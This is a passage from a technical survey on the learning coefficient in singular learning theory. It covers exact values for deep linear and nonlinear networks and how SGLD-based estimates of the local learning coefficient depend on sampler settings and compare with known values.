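λ = r(h₀ + h_N − r)/2 + (S²/ℓ − Σ eᵢ²)/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

where the sum runs over the chosen layers and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. It takes r(h₀ + h_N − r) numbers to specify a matrix of rank r, so the first term is what a regular model of such matrices would have. The other terms are the price of the spare width. A layer that is much wider than the rest drops out of them altogether, and if any layer has zero excess, only the first term remains.

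In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) express this much more simply. The coefficient is half the codimension of the set of perfect solutions, where the codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of that set. For a general loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound. For instance, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along two lines, which have codimension 1, but its λ is 1/4, not 1/2. Deep linear networks attain the bound, so Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular".

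They also proved that when T = 0, the order of the widths doesn't affect λ. For example, a network with widths 1, 10 and 10 has 110 weights and one with widths 10, 1 and 10 has only 20, but λ = 5 for both.

### Two 10×10 matrices

Take a network that multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, both 10×10. It stores 200 weights. Let T be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0, which has rank 2. Each of the three layers has an excess width of 8. With ℓ = 2, the total is S = 24, and 8 ≤ 24/2, so all three layers count. The remainder a is 0, and

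λ = 2(10 + 10 − 2)/2 + (24²/2 − 3·8²)/4 = 18 + 24 = 42

For two h×h matrices, the general formula reduces to (3h² + 2hr − r²)/8 when h − r is even, with 1/8 added when h − r is odd. Here h = 10 and r = 2, so the learning coefficient is (300 + 40 − 4)/8 = 42, and the effective parameter count is twice that, 84.

The number can be checked by counting the perfect solutions. Suppose W₂ has rank k.

- The columns of W₂ span a k-dimensional space that must contain the two directions T needs. Choosing the rest of that space takes (k − 2)(10 − k) numbers.
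- Placing the ten columns of W₂ inside the space takes 10k numbers.
- Each of the ten columns of W₁ can vary by any vector that W₂ sends to zero. That gives 10(10 − k) more.

The total is 100 + (k − 2)(10 − k), which has a maximum of 116 at k = 6. The codimension is 200 − 116 = 84, and half of that is 42.

One such solution has W₂ = diag(1,1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0) and W₁ = diag(1,1,0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1). The perfect solutions around it form a smooth surface of dimension 116, and the loss rises quadratically in the 84 directions that lead off the surface. The LLC at this point is therefore also 42.

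Another solution has W₂ equal to the identity matrix and W₁ = T. The product is the same, so the network computes the same function. But W₂ is now invertible and stays invertible under small changes, so near this solution we can describe the network by W₂ and the product P = W₂W₁, and recover W₁ as W₂⁻¹P. This change of coordinates and its inverse are both smooth, so λ does not change. In the new coordinates, the loss is a quadratic bowl in the 100 entries of P and does not depend on W₂, so λ = 100/2 = 50.

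Between these two cases lie others. The ranks of the two matrices can add up to at most 12 if the product is to have rank 2, and when they add up to exactly 12, the same counting gives the LLC directly:

| Rank of W₂ | Rank of W₁ | Dimension of the solution set nearby | LLC | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 116 | 42 | 84 |
| 7 | 5 | 115 | 42.5 | 85 |
| 8 | 4 | 112 | 44 | 88 |
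| 9 | 3 | 107 | 46.5 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

All of these weights fit perfectly, so only the penalty λ log n separates them as n grows. With 10,000 examples, solutions with λ = 42 and λ = 50 differ in free energy by 8 log n, or about 74, before constant terms. A Bayesian posterior would put nearly all its probability on the more degenerate solutions.

The solution W₁ = W₂ = T, where both matrices have rank 2, needs a different argument because the solution set crosses itself there. Arbitrarily small changes to the weights turn it into a solution of the 6-and-6 kind, so it has at least as much low-loss volume around it as those solutions do, and its λ is at most 42. No perfect solution has a λ below the global coefficient of 42, so its λ is exactly 42, although the Hessian there has rank only 36. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect λ to equal half the local codimension at every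 perfect solution of every deep linear network, but leave the proof to future work.

### More layers and a lower coefficient

Suppose the same T has to be represented by a longer chain of 10×10 matrices. The number of stored weights rises in proportion to the number of matrices, and λ falls:

| Number of matrices | Stored weights | Global learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 42 |
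| 4 | 400 | 38 |
| 8 | 800 | 36 |

Beyond eight matrices it stays at 36. Aoyagi sees the decrease as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well, since a lower λ means a smaller Bayesian prediction error. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi instead conclude from the equal-width case with T = 0 that the codimension depends mainly on width and is not very sensitive to depth. The two readings are compatible because going from one matrix to arbitrarily many does lower the coefficient, but by less than half, however wide the layers are.

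λ also tends to fall with depth when the true function comes from a randomly drawn network, but here the function itself becomes simpler, whereas in the table above it stayed the same. When the hidden widths and then the weights are drawn at random, the product of the weight matrices almost surely has rank r equal to the narrowest width. That layer then has zero excess, and λ = r(h₀ + h_N − r)/2. Each extra layer is another chance to draw a narrow width, so r tends to fall with depth, and λ falls with it. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one hidden layer of width 80, a network has 16,000 weights and λ = 4,800. Adding a second hidden layer of width 50 raises the weight count to 17,000 and lowers λ to 3,750.

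Any bias in a hidden layer of a linear network has the same effect as some bias at the output, so all the biases together add only h_N/2 to λ. In the example with two 10×10 matrices, adding 20 biases would raise the effective parameter count by 10.

### Networks with nonlinear units

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Aoyagi reduces the problem to the linear case. She removes units that are never active, groups the rest by how they split the input space, and adds up the groups' linear-network coefficients. The formula is explicit, but using it requires knowing the groups and the rank of the true function within each.

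Cullen and colleagues treat one hidden layer of units that square their input. With d_in inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, where unit j has incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weights vₖⱼ, output k is

fₖ(x) = xᵀQₖx, with Qₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ

The weights affect the function only through the p symmetric matrices Qₖ. Because of the rescaling freedom, a single unit can produce a family of such matrices of dimension d_in + p − 1. The matrices that K units can produce are sums of K members of this family, and geometers call the set of such sums (with its limit points) a secant variety. Cullen and colleagues show that λ is half its dimension, which normally gives

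λ = K(d_in + p − 1)/2

as long as K(d_in + p − 1) is less than p·d_in(d_in + 1)/2, the number of independent entries in the Qₖ. Above that ceiling, λ is half the ceiling.

The formula holds only if the network matches the truth, no unit is dead, and the units are in general position, meaning that no special relation between them makes the solution more degenerate. The secant variety must also have the dimension that simple counting predicts, which it does not always have. With ten inputs, one output and three units, counting predicts a dimension of 30, but the true dimension is 27 because a three-parameter family of ways to mix the three incoming vectors leaves Q unchanged. Cullen and colleagues therefore prove separate formulas for single-output networks with biases. One of them gives λ = 33 for ten inputs and ten or more units, provided Q has full rank. Such a network with 100 units has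 1,201 parameters, but its effective parameter count is 66, the number of coefficients in a quadratic polynomial of ten variables.

The data must also determine the Qₖ, and this condition fails for addition modulo a prime p, the application Cullen and colleagues had in mind. Each input encodes two numbers by setting one of its first p entries and one of its last p entries to 1. Two different entries in the same half are never both 1, so the parts of Qₖ that multiply them together don't affect the loss. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, one of their experimental settings, the formula gives an effective parameter count of 161,792. But the network has only 53³ = 148,877 outputs over all possible inputs, and the effective parameter count at a generic solution cannot exceed that. The formula therefore overstates λ on this task, at least for networks this wide.

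The learning coefficient of a network whose first layer stays frozen is p·min(l, K)/2, where l is the dimension of the space that the hidden features can span. This value does not count the first-layer weights, so it is not directly comparable with the formula for the full network.

For smoother units such as tanh, exact values exist mainly for networks with a single input. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives upper bounds for any number of inputs (the three layers are input, hidden and output). The bounds apply when a network has more hidden units than the true function needs. Kurumadani explains them as a shopping problem in which the budget is the number of incoming weights of the spare units, and the items are terms of the activation function's Taylor series. A term of degree s uses s units of the budget. Terms are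 taken from the lowest degree up, fractions allowed, until the budget runs out or the number of terms reaches the number of outgoing weights of the spare units. The number of terms taken is the amount that the spare units add to the bound on 2λ.

A network with one input, one output and five tanh units without biases stores ten parameters. If the true function needs only one unit, that unit contributes 2 to the effective parameter count. The four spare units contribute the number of terms, taken in order of degree, whose degrees add up to 4, and the last term can count as a fraction. If all the spare units' weights are zero, the terms have degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on, because tanh is an odd function, and the first two add up to exactly 4. If the spare units instead copy the needed unit's incoming weight and have zero outgoing weights, the degrees are 2, 3, 4 and so on, and it takes the first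 term and two thirds of the second to reach 4. The second case gives the lower total, 2 + 5/3, or about 3.7 effective parameters, which agrees with the exact value Aoyagi derived in 2009 for this one-input case.

With more inputs, the bound can exceed the exact value. For two 10×10 matrices with T = 0, the theorem gives λ ≤ 50, but the exact value is 37.5. In the proof, Kurumadani follows only part of the neighbourhood through the change of coordinates, and the most degenerate part can lie elsewhere.

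### An exact algorithm for two weights

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' algorithm accepts any polynomial loss with only two weights. To construct the Newton polygon, it marks the point (i, j) for each term w₁ⁱw₂ʲ in the loss and takes the convex hull of everything above and to the right of the marked points. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the candidate for λ is 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴, the region has its corner at (2, 4) and the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4, as before.

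In unsuitable coordinates the candidate is wrong. One of their examples leads to the loss

(w₁ + w₂)² + 2w₁⁴ + w₂⁴

Based on the squared terms, the diagonal meets the Newton polygon at (1, 1), which suggests λ = 1. But the quadratic part vanishes along the line w₂ = −w₁, where only the fourth-power terms keep the loss above zero. If we substitute u = w₁ + w₂, the lowest terms become u² and 3w₁⁴, the diagonal meets the polygon at (4/3, 4/3), and λ = 3/4. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that coordinate changes like this one lead to the right answer, but the procedure could go on forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved that it can stop after a number of steps that depends only on the degrees of the polynomial, and they identified the answer in the cases where it would otherwise never finish.

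That loss belongs to a network with one layer. They also stacked up to five layers with the same two underlying weights and with units that raise their input to the power q, for q from 2 to 4. Every value they obtained for L layers fits

λ = 3(q − 1) / (4(q^L − 1))

For q = 2, the coefficient drops from 3/4 with one layer to 3/124 with five. This pattern has been observed but not proved, and much of the drop probably comes from repeating the same weights in every layer. The five-layer computation took under four minutes for q = 2 but did not finish within an hour for q = 3.

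### Models without exact values

None of these results covers the transformers behind current language models, or deep networks with ordinary nonlinear units. For three or more weights, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no general algorithm that avoids resolving the singularities, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi consider exact calculation "generally impossible" in realistic settings. Computing the coefficient for just two weights of a transformer, with the rest frozen, would first require finding a polynomial that behaves like the loss near the trained weights, and no general method for that exists yet. Researchers have had to rely on sampling to measure LLCs for parts of transformers.

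The exact values also depend on the assumption that some setting of the weights reproduces the true function perfectly, which is rarely true outside mathematics. An estimator that recovers λ = 42 for the two matrices has passed a test in which this assumption holds, the minimum is known, and the loss is a polynomial in the weights. None of these conditions holds for a language model trained on text.

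## Estimating the coefficient by sampling near the trained weights

The standard estimator of the LLC, which Lau and colleagues introduced, replaces algebra with random sampling. It perturbs the trained weights, favouring perturbations that still fit the data well, and measures how far the loss rises on average:

λ̂(w*) = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) )

w* stands for the trained weights and E for the average over the perturbed weights w. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampling favors perturbed weights with low loss. If many nearby weights fit almost as well as w*, the average rise in loss is small and λ̂ is low.

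### From the free energy to an average loss

The derivation starts from the local free energy, whose two main terms are nLₙ(w*) and λ log n. Solving for λ gives

λ ≈ ( Fₙ(B) − nLₙ(w*) ) / log n

Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator because Fₙ(B) cannot be computed in practice. That would require integrating over a ball with as many dimensions as the network has weights, and even keeping a sampler inside the ball is difficult.

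They therefore replace the ball's hard boundary with a Gaussian pull towards w*. Weights far from w* still count, but less and less with distance:

Zₙ(w*, γ) = ∫ exp( −nLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ) dw

The localisation strength γ sets how strongly samples are pulled toward the trained weights. Later papers kept this Gaussian pull, including *From Global to Local* (2025), which compares samplers, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which specifies the Gaussian by its variance, 1/γ.

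The next step turns the free energy into an average, which a sampler can estimate. It comes from Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. Let β multiply the loss in the free energy:

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Then F(0) = 0, and F(1) is the ordinary free energy. The derivative of F at β is E_β[nLₙ(w)], the average total training loss under a posterior in which β multiplies the loss. Integrating the derivative recovers the free energy:

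F(1) = ∫₀¹ E_β[nLₙ(w)] dβ

*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) describes this as thermodynamic integration, which requires sampling at many values of β. But E_β[nLₙ(w)] decreases as β increases, because its derivative is the negative of a variance, so it equals the free energy at exactly one β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proved that this β, multiplied by log n, tends to 1 as n grows. His widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the value of E_β[nLₙ(w)] at β = 1/log n.

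A short calculation shows where 1/log n comes from. If the low-loss volume is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss K of weights drawn from the prior has a density proportional to K^(λ−1) near zero. Multiplying this density by exp(−nβK) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). The total training loss therefore averages about nLₙ(w*) + λ/β, which matches the free energy when 1/β = log n. Replacing Fₙ(B) with the WBIC and 1/log n with β in the idealized estimator gives the formula for λ̂. Furman and Lau print a version that divides by β where it should multiply.

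The gamma calculation gives λ at any β, so it may seem odd to insist on a small one. The reason is that the sampler uses the training loss, which differs from the population loss by chance. At the excess losses that matter, nK is about λ/β and the noise in it is of order √(λ/β). Relative to nK, the noise shrinks only if β does. Watanabe's main theorem makes this precise for β = β₀/log n, with β₀ any positive constant. Without the Gaussian pull, and with w* at the minimum of the population loss, it implies

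λ̂ = λ + Uₙ √(λβ/2) + a term of order β

where Uₙ is random with mean zero. If the model can match the truth, the variance of Uₙ is below 1. For the two 10×10 matrices with λ = 42 and n = 100,000, the leading random error therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1.35. In regular models Uₙ is zero.

*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the WBIC lacks the free energy's −(m−1) log log n term. This is a drawback for comparing models but helps in estimating λ. With 100,000 examples, including the term would lower the idealized estimate by 0.21 for every unit of multiplicity above 1. Multiplicity still has some effect on λ̂. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculated that perfect sampling near the crossing point of the loss (w₁w₂)², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, would give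 an estimate of 0.43 with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25.

The derivation leaves the effect of the Gaussian pull unproved. According to Lau and colleagues, Watanabe's proof extends to the version with the pull, so the localised WBIC and the localised free energy have the same leading terms, with some coefficient λ̃ in front of log n. They conjecture that λ̃ equals the LLC at w* under certain conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the conditions to future work.

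Some condition linking γ to n seems necessary. With γ fixed, the Gaussian is a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, so it cannot change the coefficient. As n grows, the average comes to depend on the most degenerate of the best weights, however far they are from w*. For the two matrices with W₂ equal to the identity and W₁ = T, the LLC is 50, but perfect sampling at fixed γ would eventually give 42, the global coefficient. γ would have to grow roughly like log n for the estimate to be 50. A real chain of samples may be too short to reach the other solutions, in which case its short length helps keep the samples near w*, which the derivation relies on γ to do.

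### Drawing the samples

The remaining task is to draw weights from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

Classical samplers compute the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is too expensive for large datasets. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011 and which needs only a minibatch of m examples per step. From the current weights w_t, the sampler moves by

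Δw_t = (ε/2) [ −nβ ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w* − w_t) ] + η_t

where ε is the step size, L_m is the average loss on the minibatch, and η_t is Gaussian noise with variance ε in every weight. The gradient term lowers the loss, the γ term pulls the weights back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. With exact gradients and very small steps, the three balance so that the weights follow p(w) in the long run.

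The whole procedure is short:

1. Compute Lₙ(w*) on the full dataset, and start the chain at w*.
2. Draw a minibatch, and compute its loss and gradient at the current weights.
3. Store the loss, then update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps, T.
5. Discard the losses from the early part of the chain, called the burn-in, and average the rest.
6. Subtract Lₙ(w*) from the average and multiply by nβ.
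7. Repeat with several independent chains, and average their estimates.

The spread between chains measures the random error of sampling, but not errors that all the chains share, such as those caused by too large a step size.

Storing the minibatch losses saves computation because the sampler already computes them to obtain the gradient. If the minibatches are drawn at random, each loss is an unbiased estimate of the full training loss at the current weights. One sample then takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step.

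A full estimate can still require a lot of computation. Lau and colleagues followed ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, through training on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each chain had 3,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or 6.1 million images. In the runs that varied the learning rate, training took 30,000 steps with 512 images each, or 15.4 million images. With one estimate every 1,000 training steps, the estimates required about twelve times as many images as training.

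With minibatches, the chain is also no longer guaranteed to produce unbiased samples. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged when the true coefficient is unknown. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a full-gradient sampler on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using between 100 and 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave similar estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets.

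### A worked example with four curvatures

A loss that is exactly quadratic shows what the settings do. Suppose that moving a distance xᵢ from w* in direction i raises the training loss by ½hᵢxᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The distribution p(w) is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) in direction i. The average rise in loss from that direction is ½hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and adding up the directions gives

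λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

Cai derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the loss has no slope at w*.

Take n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n, so that nβ is about 8,686, and let there be four directions with curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. All four are positive, so the model is regular near w* and the true effective parameter count is 4. Perfect sampling gives much less:

| Curvature | Contribution to 2λ̂ at γ = 1 | Contribution to 2λ̂ at γ = 100 |
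|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻² | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Total | 2.46 | 1.46 |

A direction contributes one half when its curvature equals γ/(nβ). Directions with curvature well above this threshold count almost fully, while those well below it barely count. The threshold is about 0.0001 at γ = 1 and 0.01 at γ = 100, so raising γ a hundredfold removes one parameter from the count.

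More data lowers the threshold, but slowly. At γ = 1, it would take about 170 million examples for the flattest direction to contribute nine tenths of its full value. At realistic dataset sizes, λ̂ therefore counts a nearly flat direction as if it were exactly flat. The formula has the same form as MacKay's count, but SGLD doesn't use the Hessian and also works where the loss is not quadratic. For the loss w⁴, which has no curvature at w = 0, the estimate is close to the correct λ of 1/4 as long as γ is small.

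### Step size and chain length

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. The quadratic case shows why both extremes cause trouble. Write aᵢ = nβhᵢ + γ for the combined strength of the loss and the pull in direction i. With exact gradients, finite steps multiply the variance in that direction, and hence its contribution to λ̂, by

1 / (1 − εaᵢ/4)

In the four-curvature example at γ = 1, a step size of 2×10⁻⁵ inflates the contribution of the sharpest direction by about 5%. A step size of 2×10⁻⁴ inflates it by 77%, and above 4.6×10⁻⁴ the chain diverges. Cai tested the formula on a quadratic loss with one weight, where λ = 1/2. For the step size used, the formula predicts an estimate of 0.526, and the measured average was 0.5275.

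Steps that are too small cause the opposite error. The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and takes time to spread out. After T small steps, the variance in direction i is approximately

(1 − exp(−εaᵢT)) / aᵢ

With a step size of 2×10⁻⁵, the direction with curvature 10⁻⁴ contributes only 0.14 to the count after 10,000 steps, and 0.45 after 100,000. Sampling networks with a wide range of curvatures takes a lot of compute because the sharpest direction limits the step size and the flattest ones determine how long the chain has to be. Urdshals and colleagues used a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight when they estimated the LLC of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

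The variance formula also shows how a short chain can make γ irrelevant. When εaᵢT is small, the variance is about εT, whatever the curvature. Stopping the chain at that point has roughly the same effect as a Gaussian pull of strength 1/(εT). Lau and colleagues set γ = 1 for both deep linear networks with about a thousand weights and ResNet18. For the linear networks, they ran 10,000 steps of size 5×10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a pull of about 200. For ResNet18, they ran 3,000 steps of size 2×10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a pull of about 1,700. To the extent that the quadratic approximation holds, the step size and chain length kept these chains near w*, and γ had little effect. A longer chain could therefore have given a higher estimate for ResNet18. Lau and colleagues used only the relative values from that experiment, with the same sampler settings for all the networks they compared.

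They advise plotting the minibatch loss along the chain and adding steps until it stops rising. The curve should be flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. The average should include only losses from the flat part, because the early ones are too low. In the deep linear experiments, they discarded the first 90% of every chain.

A flat curve is necessary but not sufficient. In the four-curvature example, the third direction's contribution to 2λ̂ grows by 0.31 between step 10,000 and step 100,000, but the average loss rises by only 0.00002, too little to notice against minibatch noise. Thousands of such directions in a network would produce a visible slope, but a few dozen might not.

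To check the step size, Lau and colleagues borrow a test from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a full-gradient sampler that corrects its own numerical errors. After proposing a move from w to w′, MALA accepts it with probability

min( 1, p(w′) q(w|w′) / ( p(w) q(w′|w) ) )

where q(w′|w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. For infinitely small steps the ratio is 1. Larger steps distort the distribution, and MALA compensates by rejecting more of them. In SGLD the number serves only as a diagnostic, and the chain makes every move regardless. Lau and colleagues recommend computing it on about one step in twenty and aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

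Their instructions for reaching this range appear to be reversed. Both their paper and Furman and Lau's recommend increasing the step size when acceptance is too low and decreasing it when acceptance is too high. Low acceptance indicates large numerical errors, which a smaller step would reduce. When acceptance is high, there is room for a larger step, which saves computation. This correction also agrees with their warning that large steps make the sampler unstable.

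The right step size varies with the network. In the deep linear experiments, Lau and colleagues lowered it from 5×10⁻⁷ for networks with a thousand weights to 2×10⁻⁸ for those with a hundred million, and raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. They tuned the settings once per size class, and some networks still had low acceptance rates or diverging chains.

### Batch size

The minibatch affects the estimate in two ways. First, its gradient is noisy, and this noise adds to the noise that SGLD injects on purpose. If the gradients of single examples have variance s² in some direction, the ratio of the unwanted variance to the intended variance is

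ε(nβ)² s² / (4m)

With nβ = 8,686, a step size of 2×10⁻⁵, batches of 500 and s = 1, the ratio is 0.75, so the chain spreads considerably further than it should. Doubling the batch size or halving the step size halves the ratio. The problem is mild when the network fits every example almost perfectly, because the gradients on single examples are close to zero.

Second, the stored losses are noisy, and the estimator multiplies their average by nβ. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 retained steps with random batches of 500 determine the average loss to within about 0.0014, which leads to an error of about 12 in λ̂. Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and then go through it in order instead of drawing each batch at random. If the retained steps cover the dataset a whole number of times, every example counts equally and most of this error cancels.

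### Why some estimates are negative

The LLC is always positive, but λ̂ is negative whenever the average loss along the chain is below Lₙ(w*). *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this cannot happen if w* is a local minimum of the training loss. Strictly speaking, the chain must also stay in the region where w* has the lowest loss. A negative estimate means one of these conditions has failed, or that sampling noise is large compared with λ.

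The first condition fails for most networks in the middle of training, because the loss still slopes downwards at the current weights. Cai works out the effect for a loss that is a pure slope, with gradient g and no curvature. The Gaussian pull then holds the chain at an average distance of nβ‖g‖/γ downhill from w*, and

λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

When nβ = 8,686, a slope of 0.001 in one direction without curvature contributes −75 to λ̂ if γ = 1 and −0.75 if γ = 100. Curvature reduces the effect but does not change its sign.

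Cai also trained five small classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and estimated the coefficient after each pass through the data. The average estimate was −3,161 after the first pass. It became positive between the eighth and ninth passes, and reached 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. The early values don't measure the number of effective parameters. The later ones also need care, because a positive estimate can still include a negative contribution from the slope. Part of a rise in λ̂ during training may therefore only reflect the slope getting smaller.

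Even if w* is a minimum, the chain may have found a region with lower loss. A smaller step size, a shorter chain or a larger γ makes this less likely, but each can also keep the chain from exploring the neighbourhood of w* properly. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, and gradually lowering the step size while lengthening the chain until the loss curve is flat again. In the ResNet18 experiments, they removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and report that these were too rare to change the curves.

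Using trained weights adds a milder complication, because the theory refers to a minimum of the population loss, while training minimizes the training loss. The estimator therefore uses the same data twice. This does no harm in a regular model. Ignoring the pull, the average estimate is d/2 at the minimum of the training loss and (1 − β)d/2 at the minimum of the population loss, a difference of 9% for n = 100,000. Watanabe warns that the gap in total training loss between the two minima is much larger in singular models, and considers it inappropriate to substitute one minimum for the other when evaluating such models. The gap matters less for λ̂, because it is multiplied by β. Lau and colleagues saw no adverse effect in deep linear networks.

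### Choosing the inverse temperature

Many researchers use values of β other than 1/log n. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, explain that SGLD often behaves better at other values, and they justify the practice with Watanabe's theorem, which allows any constant β₀ in β = β₀/log n. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows with β₀ fixed. For a single dataset, every β can be written as β₀/log n for some β₀, so the theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular value gives an accurate estimate.

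The sampler depends on n and β only through their product nβ, which should not be too large. The sharpest direction requires the step size ε to shrink in proportion to 1/(nβ), but the unwanted gradient noise grows with ε(nβ)². Even with the smaller step size, this noise's share of the total therefore rises in proportion to nβ, unless the batches grow too. With a billion examples, β = 1/log n would make nβ about 48 million. Cullen and colleagues point out that a large nβ also restricts the chain's movement, which makes the estimates noisier.

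A small nβ lets the chain drift to high losses, because the average excess loss along the chain is about λ/(nβ). For a network with λ = 1,000, an nβ of 10,000 gives an average excess of 0.1, but an nβ of 100 would give 10, far worse than the loss of 2.3 from guessing at random among ten classes. The volume law around w* cannot hold at such losses. Cullen and colleagues warn that the chain may then cross into other basins, and add that the bias of the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(nβ).

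Between these extremes, β works as what Chen and Murfet call a "resolution dial". In the four-curvature example at γ = 1, raising β from 1/log n to 1 lowers the threshold γ/(nβ) from about 0.0001 to 0.00001, and the count 2λ̂ rises from 2.46 to 3.00. Both numbers are below the true count of 4, but each is correct for its own threshold. Urdshals and colleagues say the main limitations of their work on language models are this sensitivity to the settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values.

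Chen and Murfet extend the idea of resolution from the weights to the data. They decompose the distribution of text into patterns of decreasing strength, which they call modes. Assuming that the network responds little enough to the weakest modes, they prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then describes the loss landscape for a simplified version of the data. In their view, this explains why LLC estimates for a language model can be reliable even when its weights do not exactly minimise the population loss.

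## How accurate the estimates are

### Deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights

The original tests of the SGLD estimator compared its estimates with known coefficients only for models with two weights. Furman and Lau extended the test to deep linear networks. They drew networks at random in six size classes, calculated each network's global learning coefficient from Aoyagi's formula, and compared it with the estimate. Lau and colleagues report the same experiment, with the same settings and number of networks, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

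| Approximate number of weights | Hidden layers | Layer widths | Training examples | Networks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

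They drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, then reduced some of the matrices to a random rank so that the networks would differ in degeneracy. The labels were each network's own outputs, without noise. They ran the estimator at the weights that had generated the data and at weights learned from that data in 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In both cases the estimates follow the exact values closely across all six classes.

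The papers plot the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ for each class but give no average, so it is hard to say as a percentage how closely the estimates match the true values. Errors are also hard to see on the main plots because the axes are logarithmic. A 20% error moves a point by at most a tenth of the distance between 1,000 and 10,000.

Some networks are missing from the table because their chains diverged. Lau and colleagues mention about 600 runs in total, including failures, but the table accounts for only 545. If they planned 100 networks per class, 46 of the 55 missing runs were in the largest class, although a shortage of computing time may explain some of them. The accuracy at 100 million weights therefore reflects only the runs that succeeded, at settings tuned once for the whole class.

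Lau and colleagues also compared two different quantities. The estimator measures the LLC at particular weights, while Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC of any perfect solution. They did not expect the two to differ much. But for two 10×10 matrices whose product has rank 2, the LLC of a perfect solution ranges from 42 to 50. Reducing only one matrix to rank 2, as their procedure could do, gives a solution with an LLC of 50. A correct estimate of 50 would then look 19% too high compared with the formula's 42, and an estimate of 42 would be too low.

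### Five samplers compared with exact local values

Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland removed this mismatch in *From Global to Local*. They used linear networks with the same width in every layer, for which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's results give the LLC at individual solutions. Their "special" solutions are the most degenerate ones, like W₁ = W₂ = T in the example with two matrices, and their LLC equals the global coefficient. For their "generic" solutions, they chose the rank of each matrix at random and found the LLC by solving a series of integer optimisation problems. The number of these problems grows quickly with network size, so they tested generic solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, but special solutions in networks with up to 100 million.

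They compared SGLD with four other samplers. Two of them, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum to the chain. The other two, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt the step size to each weight. RMSProp-SGLD keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and uses the step size

ε / (√v + a)

for that weight, where a is a small constant. Weights with large gradients take small steps, and the others can move faster. This eases the conflict in plain SGLD, where the sharpest direction limits the step size for all the others.

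On special solutions with about 10 million weights, every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size. But a significant fraction of the SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights, and the comparison was less clear at 100,000.

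*From Global to Local* recommends RMSProp-SGLD partly because its failures are easy to spot, which matters for networks with no known coefficient to check against. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, which no LLC can exceed. AdamSGLD's estimates get worse gradually, so its failures are harder to notice.

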